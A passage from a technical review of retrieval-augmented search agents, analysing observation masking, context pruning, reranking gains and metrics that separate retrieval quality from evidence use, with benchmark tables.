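| Qwen3.6-35B | BM25 | 47 | 45.5 | 48.2 | +2.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 72 | 46.1 | 55.7 | +9.6 | 26.2 |
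| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 75 | 48.0 | 53.7 | +5.7 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | AgentIR | 79 | 48.1 | 58.9 | +10.8 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AgentIR | 80 | 54.9 | 63.0 | +8.1 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 86 | 55.9 | 66.3 | +10.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | AgentIR | 88 | 62.9 | 74.6 | +11.7 | 53.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | AgentIR | 90 | 63.3 | 73.3 | +10.0 | 74.3 |
| OpenResearcher-30B | AgentIR | 87 | 68.6 | 71.2 | +2.6 | 36.6 |
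| Qwen3.6-35B | AgentIR | 88 | 72.5 | 76.2 | +3.7 | 21.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | AgentIR | 92 | 79.4 | 79.5 | +0.1 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | AgentIR | 93 | 80.5 | 84.3 | +3.8 | 57.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | AgentIR | 93 | 80.7 | 79.6 | −1.1 | 48.3 |

Zhang and colleagues see three regimes in these results:

- **Weak retriever.** With BM25, masking adds a modest 6 to 7 points for most models. The searches find only about half of the gold documents, so clearing away the noise leaves little evidence to use.
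- **Strong retriever, mid-capacity model.** The gain peaks at 11.7 points for Qwen3.5-35B with AgentIR. The evidence is in the context, but the model has trouble picking it out.
- **Strong retriever, strong model.** Once unmasked accuracy passes about 70%, masking adds little or does harm. These models can already ignore most of the noise, so masking is more likely to cost them evidence they would have used.

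Model size does not determine the regime. With AgentIR, Qwen3.5-35B gained 11.7 points and Qwen3.6-35B gained 3.7, although the two models have the same architecture and number of parameters.

Several results fit the three regimes badly. Qwen3.6-35B gained only 2.7 points with BM25, less than half as much as the other models with that retriever. The four setups that scored between 45% and 49% without masking gained between 2.7 and 10.8 points. OpenResearcher started below 70% and gained 2.6 points, while gpt-oss-20b started only five points lower and gained 10.0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max is one of the strongest models in the table, yet masking removed about a fifth of its errors, a gain of 3.8 points.

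There is little evidence that masking harms strong models. Tongyi DeepResearch's loss of 1.1 points is about nine questions out of 830. The table gives one figure per setup with no error range, and the models' outputs vary from run to run, so a loss of that size could be due to chance.

Results on the live web are even noisier because the test sets are smaller. On GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, gpt-oss-120b fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. This is the largest loss in the study, but it amounts to only five of the 103 questions. On the 100 questions of xbench-DeepSearch, the same model rose from 70.0% to 78.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's higher starting accuracy on GAIA, but a gap of 2.8 points seems too small to turn a large gain into a loss. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max gained at most one point on each of the three live-web sets.

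The broad pattern on BrowseComp-Plus is still fairly convincing. All six gains of more than 8 points came from setups with a dense retriever and a starting accuracy between 46% and 64%.

### What masking fixes and what it breaks

A small net gain can result from many changes in both directions. For Qwen3.5-35B with AgentIR, masking corrected about three answers for every one it made wrong. Given the net gain of 11.7 points, that means roughly 146 answers were corrected and 49 were made wrong. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio was about one to one. Some answers would also change if the same agent ran again, so masking did not cause all of these changes.

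In every BrowseComp-Plus setup, agents made 20 to 92 more tool calls per question when older search results were masked. On questions they answered correctly only with masking, the model still read less input in total, because the context at each step was shorter. On questions they answered correctly only without masking, masking increased the total input, as the agents searched again and reopened pages.

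One pair of runs shows how the extra searching can help. The agent had to name a guitarist who formed a band at high school in the 1970s and died in 2003. Without masking, it settled on a Moroccan band and gave a wrong name after 24 rounds. With masking, it followed wrong leads for about 30 rounds before a search turned up Sankomota, a band from Lesotho, and it correctly answered "Frank Leepa".

In another pair, gpt-oss-120b had to find the month in which a celebrity couple's relationship ended. An interview dated the breakup to June 2023 and the announcement to August. The unmasked agent opened the interview and answered correctly. The masked agent saw the same facts in a search snippet but never opened the page. After masking hid the snippet, it relied on a news report of the announcement and answered "August 2023" with 97% confidence.

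Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the hidden snippet, but that may not fully explain it. The agent had repeated both dates in its reasoning, which masking does not remove, so the right month was still in its context when it chose the more recent article.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the size of an unmasked run's context and an estimate of its signal-to-noise ratio could predict which questions masking would fix. They measured this with AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a case that masking fixed above one it did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.80 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max and 0.74 for gpt-oss-120b, but 0.54 for Qwen3.5-4B with BM25. For the strong models, masking mostly fixed runs with large contexts and sparse evidence. Masking only those runs might keep the gains and avoid some of the harm, but they did not test this.

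### Whether agents still use the old text

To see what the models draw on, Zhang and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. They took 150 unmasked runs from each of three Qwen setups and measured attention at the start of every reasoning step. The models' earlier reasoning received 53.7% of the attention and search results 25.6%. The rest went to the instructions, the question and the current step.

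Search results make up over 85% of the text in such runs, so a token of reasoning received at least ten times as much attention as a token of search results. Attention to results also fell quickly with age. The latest observation received about 10%, the one before it 1.7%, and older ones about 0.7% each. Attention to reasoning rose again for the earliest steps, where the agent had set out its plan.

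Low attention does not prove that text is useless, for several reasons:

- The figures average over many attention heads, and one head may be enough to copy a date from an old page.
- They cover only the first token of each reasoning step, before the model has begun to write about a particular fact.
- Three-quarters of the layers in these models use another form of attention, which the measurement leaves out.
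- An average over thousands of steps hides the rare step at which an old page decides the answer.

The measurements don't explain why masking old results raised accuracy by 3.7 to 8.1 points in these three setups. If the models simply ignored those results, hiding them would change little. Small amounts of attention to a lot of text may add up. Or the length of the context may affect when the agent stops, which would fit the extra searching.

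Agents rarely reopened pages from the middle of a run. They mostly returned to the page they had just fetched or to the first one, especially with masking. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the middle pages are dispensable. But an unmasked agent has little need to reopen a page that is still in its context, and masking leaves only the old query, which may not indicate what the page contained.

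The AgentIR experiments give better evidence that agents can do without old results. Chen and colleagues found that adding older reasoning to the search query, on top of the latest reasoning, did not improve accuracy. However, this only shows what the retriever needs, and the model may need more detail to write the answer.

### Short searches, long searches and larger models

Xue and colleagues' result does not conflict with Zhang and colleagues'. Xue and colleagues gained only about two points by removing earlier documents, but their contexts averaged about 2,300 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' rule keeps the last five observations, so it would have hidden nothing in a run of two or three searches.

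The results from Xia and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the three regimes. On BrowseComp-Plus, keeping only the latest three turns of results raised Qwen3.5-397B from 72.0% to 78.3% and GLM-4.7 from 65.6% to 80.2%. These scores are averages over five runs, and the gains are too large to be chance. By Zhang and colleagues' account, a model that starts at 72% should gain little.

Removing old results seems to have helped mainly by keeping the agents searching. For GLM-4.7, the share of runs without an answer fell from 7.6% to 0.1%, and the share that gave up or ended in an uncertain wrong answer fell from 26.0% to 18.4%. These drops total 15.1 points, enough to cover the whole 14.6-point gain. For Qwen3.5-397B, the corresponding drops cover 6.1 points of the 6.3-point gain. Both agents also made about twice as many tool calls, up from around 15 per question.

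Zhang and colleagues' agents may have had less of this problem even before masking. With three model and retriever pairs, their unmasked setup scored 11 to 13 points above the best published results for the same pairs, and they warn that a weak setup makes any pruning look useful. The studies also used different models, tools and turn limits. How often an agent stops too early may predict the benefit of masking better than the agent's accuracy does, but neither study tested this.

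Hiding or removing older results can also help large models on the live web. *GLM-5* reports that hiding results older than the last five rounds raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 55.3% to 62.0%. Adding a rule that clears the whole history when the context grows too long raised it to 75.9%. *Rufus-Air* (2026) treats such restarts as repeated attempts at the question and leaves them out of its own evaluation, so the second increase may come more from extra attempts than from a cleaner context.

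### Letting the agent choose what to remove

A tool result's age is only a rough guide to whether an agent will need it later. *ContextRender* (2026) used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, to test rules for choosing which tool results to keep. Some results still mattered over 25 turns after the agent received them. A rule based on age, relevance and whether the agent had already reused a result kept about three times as many of these as a rule based on age and relevance alone.

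An agent that judges relevance for itself may also reject a page too soon. The Mack Rides article, for example, would look irrelevant if the agent found it before learning who made Lost Gravity. *Navigating Sparse Evidence* (2026) examined this risk in an agent that searches page images. Letting the agent reopen rejected pages recovered almost no evidence and slightly lowered accuracy, from 77.16% to 76.79%. There was little to recover because the trained agent already kept most pages it was unsure about.

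*Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) points out that choosing what to remove takes extra notes and tool calls, which can add more work than they save when little of the task remains or most results are still relevant. Some systems choose what to keep instead. The agent in *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (2026) stores up to ten selected documents outside its context, and average recall on three multi-hop sets rose from 60.8% to 79.3%.

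Chroma (2026), a database company, trained a model called Context-1 to delete passages during a search. The model is based on gpt-oss-20b. It returns a ranked list of documents for another model to read and does not answer questions itself.

Context-1 can search, look for exact patterns, read a document or prune passages from its context. Each search reranks 50 candidates and leaves out passages the agent has already seen. After every turn, the agent sees how much of its token budget it has used. Near the limit, the system rejects every tool call except pruning, so the agent must prune passages or finish.

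Training had two stages. The model first imitated search runs by larger models such as Kimi K2.5, mostly runs that had found much of the evidence. Reinforcement learning followed, with eight attempts at each question. The main reward combines precision $P$, the share of returned documents that are relevant, with recall $R$, the share of relevant documents returned:

$$F = \frac{(1 + w)PR}{wP + R}$$

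The weight $w$ starts at 16 and falls to 4, so that the model first learns to find evidence and then to be selective. Suppose a question has five relevant documents. At $w = 16$, returning ten documents, four of them relevant, scores 0.76, while returning only two documents, both relevant, scores 0.41. At $w = 4$, the scores are 0.67 and 0.45.

The model also earns credit for every relevant document it saw, including those it later pruned. Without this credit, it tended to stop after one or two broad searches. It earns a bonus for returning a passage with the final answer and is penalized for pruning in many small steps or searching for too many turns.

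After training, the model's pruning decisions were right 94.1% of the time, up from 82.4%. The share of relevant documents it found rose from 64.0% to 73.9%, and the share it returned rose from 36.1% to 64.1%. It returned almost nine-tenths of the relevant documents it found, up from a little over half, so most of the improvement came from choosing documents better rather than finding more.

Chroma also compared larger models using a 24,000-token budget with the pruning tool and a 200,000-token budget without it. The next table shows how often the returned documents contained the answer, in percent. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the small budget and the second for the large one. The finance questions are about company filings, and LongSeal mixes one useful document with many misleading ones.

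| Model | BrowseComp-Plus | Finance | LongSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 66 | 42 | 41 |
| Context-1 | 87 | 64 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82 → 94 | 65 → 80 | 85 → 89 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 87 → 86 | 76 → 82 | 82 → 88 |
| Opus 4.5 | 87 → 92 | 82 → 90 | 81 → 88 |

Context-1 did far better than the model it came from, and on BrowseComp-Plus it matched much larger models. But in eight of nine cases, the larger models did better with more context space and no pruning. Chroma attributes this to a model's tendency to finish early when it is repeatedly told to prune or finish. Masking led agents to search more, perhaps because it removes text without telling them that space is short.

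The comparison changes both the budget and the tool, so it does not show that pruning itself is harmful. Chroma also does not report a version of Context-1 trained without pruning, so it is unclear how much of the model's improvement comes from deleting text and how much from training on search.

A larger budget did not always lead to better answers, either. In a test on hard academic questions, Opus 4.6 answered from the documents each search model had returned. Removing the tight budget raised accuracy when Sonnet 4.5 did the searching, but slightly lowered it when GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5 did.

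## Telling better retrieval from better use of evidence

Reranking 50 candidates per search raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 41.4% to 56.0%. Some of that gain may come from better retrieval, which brings more of the evidence into the context. Some may come from better *context utilisation*, meaning the model more often answers correctly from evidence already in its context, perhaps because fewer distractors surround it.

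Let $p$ be the share of questions whose evidence reached the context, $a$ the accuracy on those questions and $b$ the accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1 - p)\,b$$

Better retrieval raises $p$, and better use of evidence raises $a$. With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$, accuracy is 52%. Raising $p$ to 0.7 increases accuracy to 59%, while raising $a$ to 0.9 instead increases it to 58%. The results are so close that we can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two changed.

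Reranking can raise either $p$ or $a$. Moving the Mack Rides article from eighth place to second brings a missing document into the top five, which raises $p$. If both evidence articles were already in the top five, replacing the Condor article with a harmless one can raise $a$. A single reordering often does both, because every document that enters the top five pushes another one out.

### What counts as having the evidence

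Xue and colleagues report three measures for their search agents, each divided by the total number of questions:

- *Recall rate* is the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the correct answer, or $p$.
- *Recall accuracy* is the share for which the text contains the answer and the agent also gets it right, or $p \times a$.
- *Accuracy* is the share the agent gets right, whatever it retrieved.

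Despite its name, recall accuracy must be divided by the recall rate, $p$, to get $a$. Xue and colleagues treat the gap between the recall rate and recall accuracy as a sign that irrelevant text interferes with the model. But that gap equals $p(1 - a)$, which grows with $p$ even if the model uses its evidence equally well. With $a$ fixed at 0.7, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 widens the gap from 15 points to 21, so better retrieval would look like more interference.

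Retrieved text can also contain the answer string without supporting every hop, as the Lost Gravity example showed. Checking for the string is almost meaningless when the answer is "yes".

The definition of $p$ can determine whether errors are attributed to retrieval or to the model's use of evidence. *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* (2026) describes a system that retrieves from a stored archive. With 4,000 tokens of context, it found at least some evidence for 96.6% of questions, but only 39.3% of the core evidence on average, and it answered 60.7% of questions correctly. Retrieval was nearly perfect if $p$ counts questions with any evidence found, which implies that the model failed to use much of what it received, but retrieval was poor if $p$ is the average share of core evidence found.

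Liu and Zhu use human relevance labels to classify each failed run on BrowseComp-Plus as a *retrieval gap* if the agent never retrieved a gold document, or a *utilisation gap* if it retrieved at least one. Retrieval gaps made up 48.0% of errors for Kimi K2.6 and 51.6–64.1% for the other five agents. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy (69.2% and 68.6%), but most of Kimi's errors were utilisation gaps and most of DeepSeek's were retrieval gaps. Liu and Zhu conclude that equally accurate agents can need opposite fixes, although these two agents' shares of retrieval gaps may differ by as little as four points.

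A failed run that found a gold document but missed the evidence for an earlier hop also counts as a utilisation gap. The method therefore probably overstates how often systems fail to use the evidence they retrieve on multi-hop questions.

The same labels help explain the runs that filled the context window. When Liu and Zhu left out unfinished runs, the share of retrieval gaps among Tongyi DeepResearch's errors fell from 56.9% to 39.0%. They attribute the fall to runs that overflowed after finding gold documents, but leaving out such runs would have raised the share. Judging by these figures, about six in ten of the unfinished runs had never found a gold document, so much of the overflow resulted from poor searching.

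An agent may retrieve a page but see only a preview of it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the question came with a hint that named a wrong answer. Qwen3.5 adopted the wrong answer in ten cases. The gold page appeared in its search results in eight of them, but Qwen3.5 opened the page in only three. Nemotron adopted the wrong answer in 21 cases and retrieved the gold page in none of them. Nemotron therefore failed at retrieval, but how to classify Qwen3.5's errors depends on whether a preview counts as having the evidence.

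### Splitting the gain from reranking

Sharifymoghaddam and Lin report recall and accuracy for each reranking depth, which allows a rough split. Let $R$ be recall and $u$ = accuracy / $R$. Comparing two setups, with $\Delta$ for the change between them and a bar for the average of the two, gives

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = \Delta R \cdot \bar{u} + \bar{R} \cdot \Delta u$$

The first term is the part of the gain that goes with higher recall, and the second is the remainder. For gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, recall rose from 56.2% to 71.3% between depth 0 and depth 50, while $u$ rose from 0.737 to 0.785. The recall term is 15.1 × 0.761 = 11.5 points, and the remainder is 63.7 × 0.048 = 3.1 points. The split is not in the paper, but the same calculation on its figures for all six agents gives:

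| Agent | Effort | Recall, d = 0 → 50, % | Accuracy gain, points | With recall | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 18.9 → 28.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 | −0.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 44.0 → 59.7 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 56.2 → 71.3 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Low | 25.4 → 37.8 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medium | 47.2 → 65.6 | 17.5 | 16.0 | 1.6 |
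| gpt-oss-120b | High | 61.4 → 74.9 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 0.9 |

Nearly four-fifths or more of each gain is associated with higher recall. The share is similar in Meng and colleagues' best setup, at about 9.5 of 11.7 points. Rerunning an agent can change its accuracy by a point or two, so what remains of most gains is too small to interpret.

The split suggests, but does not prove, that reranking helps mainly by finding more evidence. Recall here is the average share of evidence documents found, not the share of questions with complete evidence. If each question needs two documents, an agent that finds one for every question has 50% recall but may answer almost none correctly. An agent that finds both for half the questions and neither for the rest has the same recall but may answer nearly half correctly. If reranking tends to find the one document missing from a chain, $u$ will rise even though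 the model uses evidence no better than before.

$u$ is also not a true conditional accuracy. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b answered 28.2% of questions correctly with a recall of 25.4%, so its $u$ was above 1. *CORE* reports that accuracy was far above evidence recall for every agent system it tested on a version of BrowseComp-Plus. Accuracy can exceed recall when the agent needs only one of several documents that support the same step, or when the model learned the answer in training.

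Reranking also changes later searches. If it brings up the article that names Mack Rides, the agent's next query improves, and the extra evidence from that query counts towards recall. Part of that gain comes from the agent reading the article correctly. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin attribute the gains to better retrieval rather than to a change in how the agents search, because the number of searches fell by at most 12%. But an agent can make the same number of searches with quite different queries.

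The remainder also includes everything else that affects accuracy. When Meng and colleagues replaced truncated documents with shorter passages, using the SPLADE-v3 retriever, recall fell by 8.3 points and accuracy rose by 4.0. Under the formula, recall accounts for −7.1 points and the remainder for +11.1. Much of that +11.1 probably reflects the larger share of runs that finished rather than better reading of the evidence.

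Comparing two agents at equal recall shows the effect of the model more directly. At depth 20 and high effort, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b found nearly the same share of the evidence (68.8% and 68.6%), but the larger model answered 59.0% of questions correctly and the smaller one 52.7%. Better use of evidence probably explains much of the difference, though the larger model may also be able to answer more questions without the evidence.

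### Correct answers without the evidence

If $b$ stayed constant, experimenters could measure it once by asking the questions without search. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this assumption with six models, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Without tools, the models solved 26.1% of questions on average. When they searched the BrowseComp-Plus corpus with every evidence document removed, the average fell to 6.2%. Kimi-K2.6 dropped from 25.5% to 2.3%.

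*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) concludes that the models use search mainly to confirm guesses from memory, and that the remaining documents lead them away from correct guesses. The difference may also arise because a model without tools has little choice but to guess, whereas a search agent that finds no support may give up. In either case, accuracy without search is a poor estimate of $b$. It also follows that reranking could raise $b$ by removing passages that lead the model to abandon a correct guess.

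Partial evidence makes $b$ even harder to determine. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues tested eleven models on chemistry questions of one to four hops. On questions that a model could not answer from memory, accuracy averaged 77.9% when the searches covered every hop and 49.2% when they missed at least one. By contrast, when Liu and Zhu's agents missed the gold documents on questions where another agent found one, they answered only 2.2% correctly.

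The two figures measure different things. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, a chemistry study by Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), an agent that missed one hop might still have found the other three, including the one with the answer. The 28.7-point gap between covered and uncovered questions also overstates the effect of the missing evidence if the searches tend to miss hops on harder questions.

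One way to limit answers from memory is to ask about recent facts. *LiveBrowseComp* introduces 335 questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before the set was built, leaving out widely reported events. Every model scored below 2% without search. This approach works only until newer models learn those facts.

### Giving every model the same evidence

Experimenters can take retrieval out of the comparison by supplying the evidence themselves. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, asks each model the same questions under four conditions. (This is not the Xia of the context-rot study.)

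- **No evidence:** the question alone.
- **Full context:** all the passages for the question, both evidence and distractors.
- **Retrieved:** the top three chunks that a lexical retriever finds among those passages, with the question as the query.
- **Evidence only:** the labelled evidence passages and nothing else.

The measure, ONCU (oracle-reference normalized context utilization), expresses the score $S_c$ in condition $c$ as a share of the improvement that the evidence alone makes possible:

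$$\text{ONCU}(c) = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{evidence only}} - S_{\text{no}}}$$

An ONCU of 0 means that the model did no better with the context than with no evidence, and 1 means that it did as well as with the evidence alone. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen2.5-14B scored 18.6% F1 with no evidence, 54.9% with the full context and 77.4% with only the evidence. Its full-context ONCU is (54.9 − 18.6)/(77.4 − 18.6) = 0.62.

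For the published values, Xia instead computes the ratio for each group of similar questions, limits each result to between 0 and 1, and averages across the groups. This gives 0.61 in the example. The next table shows F1 in percent and the published ONCU values.

| Model and dataset | No evidence | Retrieved | Full context | Evidence only | ONCU, retrieved | ONCU, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
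| Qwen2.5-14B, HotpotQA | 24.1 | 59.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Gemma3-12B, HotpotQA | 29.1 | 56.1 | 66.8 | 79.1 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 18.6 | 37.8 | 54.9 | 77.4 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Gemma3-12B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.4 | 39.5 | 53.7 | 78.3 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The full-context column measures how well a model uses the evidence, because all the evidence is in the context. Qwen2.5-14B scored 22.5 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA when distractors surrounded the evidence, but only 3.4 points lower on HotpotQA.

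Scores in the retrieved column depend on both how much of the evidence the retriever found and how well the model used it. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the lexical retriever found all the evidence for only 36.8% of questions, which largely explains why three chunks gave a lower F1 than the full context (37.8% against 54.9%). Removing the distractors did not make up for the missing evidence. With 16 chunks from a dense retriever, the share of questions with all the evidence rose to 75.6% and F1 rose to 46.8%.

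Xia also added a small cross-encoder that reranked up to 128 candidates and passed on 8 to 24 chunks. With the best setting for each of five models, F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 0.4 to 5.3 points below the full-context score. On HotpotQA, reranking beat the full context for one model, Llama3.1-8B, by less than a point. These results do not show how much reranking contributed, because the reranked contexts also held far more than three chunks.

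ONCU has some weaknesses as a summary. The ratio has no meaning when the evidence does not raise the model's score, so Xia leaves out those groups. On HotpotQA, this removed 9 of 38 groups for Qwen2.5-14B, all of them made up of comparison questions, whose answers a model can often guess. ONCU also depends on how the scores are averaged. Gemma3-12B's full-context ONCU on 2WikiMultiHopQA is 0.37 as published but 0.48 when calculated from its overall scores. The four F1 scores are easier to interpret than the ratio.

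Long contexts seem to severely reduce the use of evidence on a separate set of synthetic questions. Qwen2.5-14B's full-context ONCU was 0.999 at 4,000 tokens, 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. Multiplying each value by its context length gives roughly 4,000 to 5,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the model recovered almost nothing from evidence in the first four-fifths of the text and everything from evidence in the last tenth.

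Xia interprets this as a failure to use evidence at certain lengths and positions, but the same pattern would appear if the software had silently cut off all but about the last 5,000 tokens. Xia set a window of 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented this, but the pattern is regular enough that the synthetic results need checking before anyone relies on them. The HotpotQA results do not seem to have this problem, since the models almost always cited some of the evidence.

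A model given the evidence may still answer from memory. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing facts in the documents and checking whether the model's answer changes with them. If the article on Mack Rides placed the company in Norway, the correct answer would become "Norway", and a model that still answered "Germany" would be relying on memory. The benchmark runs each question with three different substituted values, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

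In that benchmark, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones at picking a fact out of noisy documents, partly because they copied the text word for word. Larger models tended to paraphrase, and GPT-4 models sometimes gave the month and year of a date but left out the day. A utilisation score can therefore depend partly on how a model words its answers. Altered facts may also make a model distrust the documents, which would lower its score for a reason that seldom arises in ordinary use.

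Even recent models differ in how much they lose to poor retrieval and how much to poor use of the evidence. *VELD-QA* (2026) compares answers from retrieved pages with answers from the gold pages of long documents. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra did only slightly worse with retrieved pages when those included all the gold pages, but much worse when some were missing. The Gemini models did considerably worse even when every gold page was present. Better retrieval should therefore help the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra most, while the Gemini models also need cleaner contexts or more careful reading.

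### Ideal evidence is not a ceiling

ONCU and the oracle test on BrowseComp-Plus both use as their reference the score a model gets when given only the labelled evidence. The chemistry study shows that an agent can beat this kind of score, so it should not be treated as the best that any search could achieve.

Astaraki and colleagues tested eleven models on 1,186 questions under three conditions. In the first, models answered from memory. In the second, they received one gold passage for each hop, all at once. In the third, they searched a corpus up to five times, getting ten passages per search and writing a partial answer before each new query. Accuracy averaged 37.2% from memory, 69.1% with the gold passages and 80.9% with iterative search. All eleven models did better when they searched.

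Gold passages averaged 188 tokens, so even a four-hop question came with only about 750 tokens of ideal evidence, which is not too long for the models to read. A more likely explanation is that the models without built-in reasoning had no chance to reason before answering. GPT-4o averaged 10 tokens of output with the ideal evidence and 449 when it searched.

To test this, Astaraki and colleagues gave three models the ideal evidence again, this time telling them to reason step by step. The figures are accuracy in percent.

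| Model | Ideal evidence | Ideal evidence, step by step | Iterative search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |

Reasoning closed about four-fifths of the gap for each model. Searching still scored three to four points higher, and the standard Claude model used fewer output tokens when searching. Astaraki and colleagues attribute the remaining lead to receiving evidence in stages, each matched to the current reasoning step.

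However, the search condition also gave the models access to other documents, which might confirm a fact, give another name for a chemical or support the answer by a different route. The experiment does not separate the effect of staging from the effect of this extra evidence. Showing the models the same gold passages one hop at a time, without search, would separate the two.

Searching also made models miss some questions they could otherwise answer. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only when it searched, but its overall gain was 2.7 points because it missed many others that it had answered correctly from the ideal evidence. Across all eleven models, searching turned an average of 6.7% of the correct answers from memory into wrong ones.

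Other studies also find that a model's score with only the labelled evidence is not an upper limit. In *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width*, a model scored 69.7% with only the gold evidence and 74.2% with the full archive of about 70,000 tokens. The scores imply a test of 89 questions, so the difference is four answers and could be chance. On BrowseComp-Plus, the labelled documents for some questions were too long for Qwen3-32B's context window. Chen and colleagues count 50 such failures, more than a third of the model's errors in the oracle test, and these are not evidence of poor retrieval or poor reading.

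The score a model gets when given ideal evidence is still a useful reference point if the model can reason freely and the evidence fits in its context window. If a system scores lower with retrieved evidence, this suggests that evidence is missing or that distractors are doing harm. But better retrieval could raise the system's score by more than this gap, and a system that beats the ideal-evidence score has not necessarily found better documents.

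### Removing documents and running the search again

Giving a model a fixed context tests how well it reads, but not how a document changes the rest of a search. The deletion test in *Bridge Evidence* measures this effect by rerunning an agent's search without one of the documents it read. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared each new run with the original on the F1 of the final answer, the ranking of evidence in the next search's results, and the number of turns.

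The score is the sum of the three differences, each scaled by its observed range. A document whose deletion changes nothing scores 1.4, and a higher score means the document helped. Saving one turn adds 0.2, as much as raising the answer's F1 by 0.4. A document can therefore count as helpful for shortening the search, even if the answer stayed the same.

Over 23,322 observations, this score had a correlation of −0.026 with the same document's benefit to a separate reader that did no searching. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that a document's usefulness to a reader barely predicts its usefulness to a search agent.

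That is probably too strong. Only 3.3% of the documents improved the reader's answer, which leaves little variation for measuring a correlation. As the paper notes, this also means that the share of documents that helped only the search (35.7%) is almost exactly what two unrelated scores would produce (35.6%).

Using retrieval and reranking scores instead of the reader avoids this problem, and the correlation was still only −0.016. But the agent saw only the top ten of 50 reranked paragraphs, so the comparison leaves out most of those that the reranker scored poorly. A reranker could keep useless paragraphs out of the top ten and still fail to order those ten by usefulness, so the result is weak evidence against reranking.

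Deleting one document at a time also undervalues documents whose facts appear elsewhere. If two articles name Mack Rides as the maker of Lost Gravity, the agent can still find the maker when either one is deleted, so both look useless. Rerunning the search with nothing deleted would show how much of the variation comes from the model's inconsistency.

Rerunning a search for every document takes a lot of computation. *LOTAPO* (2026), a method for training search agents, avoids this by replacing one search, both the query and its results, with a marker and measuring how likely the model then is to find the correct answer. It leaves the later searches unchanged. In the Lost Gravity example, replacing the first search would leave the second query, "Mack Rides", in the context. The model could still answer "Germany", so the first search would get too little credit for supplying the name.

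Deletion also shortens the context, which can itself affect the model. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards an agent during training according to how much each search's results help compared with a substitute. Agents trained with random documents as the substitute averaged 43.0% exact match, and those trained with an empty space averaged 40.3%. Most of the loss was on multi-hop questions, where the differences in length add up over several searches. This evidence is indirect because it comes from how well the trained agents performed, but it suggests that a removal test should replace the deleted document with neutral text of the same length.

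### Citations, support and attention

Some measures of how a model uses evidence do not require changing the context. They are based on what the model wrote or which text it drew on, so they are easy to apply to finished runs. They can help locate a problem, but they cannot show that a document caused an answer.

A citation shows that the model connected a page with its answer, but the model may still have misread the page. The Gemini models in *VELD-QA* often cited the correct page but gave the wrong value from it. A model can also answer from memory and cite a page that happens to match.

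Citations are also an unreliable guide to why an answer is wrong. Xia used rules to sort failures into types, such as citing none of the evidence, or citing all of it but combining it incorrectly. The rules matched the final human labels on only 51% of 300 failed answers. The two annotators agreed on 71% before they settled their differences, so the types themselves are hard to tell apart.

*LiveBrowseComp* counts retrieved evidence as used if it appears in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. By this measure, four models used only 24.7–32.2% of the evidence they retrieved. The true share may be higher, because an agent might use a fact later, and it doesn't need to mention a document that repeats information it already has.

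In the chemistry study, the "sufficiency score" is the share of sentences in an agent's partial answers that the retrieved text supports. Despite its name, it does not measure whether the evidence is enough to answer the question. As this score went from low to high, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 85.9% among runs that covered at least 80% of the hops, and from 30.6% to 66.5% among runs with lower coverage. Accuracy was higher when coverage or support was higher, but easier questions probably raise all three.

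The study also reports that for 87.3% of wrong answers, the correct answer had appeared in the retrieved text at some step. Astaraki and colleagues conclude that combining evidence is the main bottleneck. However, their system kept only the two best passages from each earlier search, so the passage containing the answer may no longer have been in the context when the model needed it. Some of these failures may therefore have occurred because the system dropped the passage, rather than because the model read it poorly.

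As already described for observation masking, attention measures show how much weight a model gives to a piece of text, but not whether the answer would change without it.

### An experiment that would separate the two

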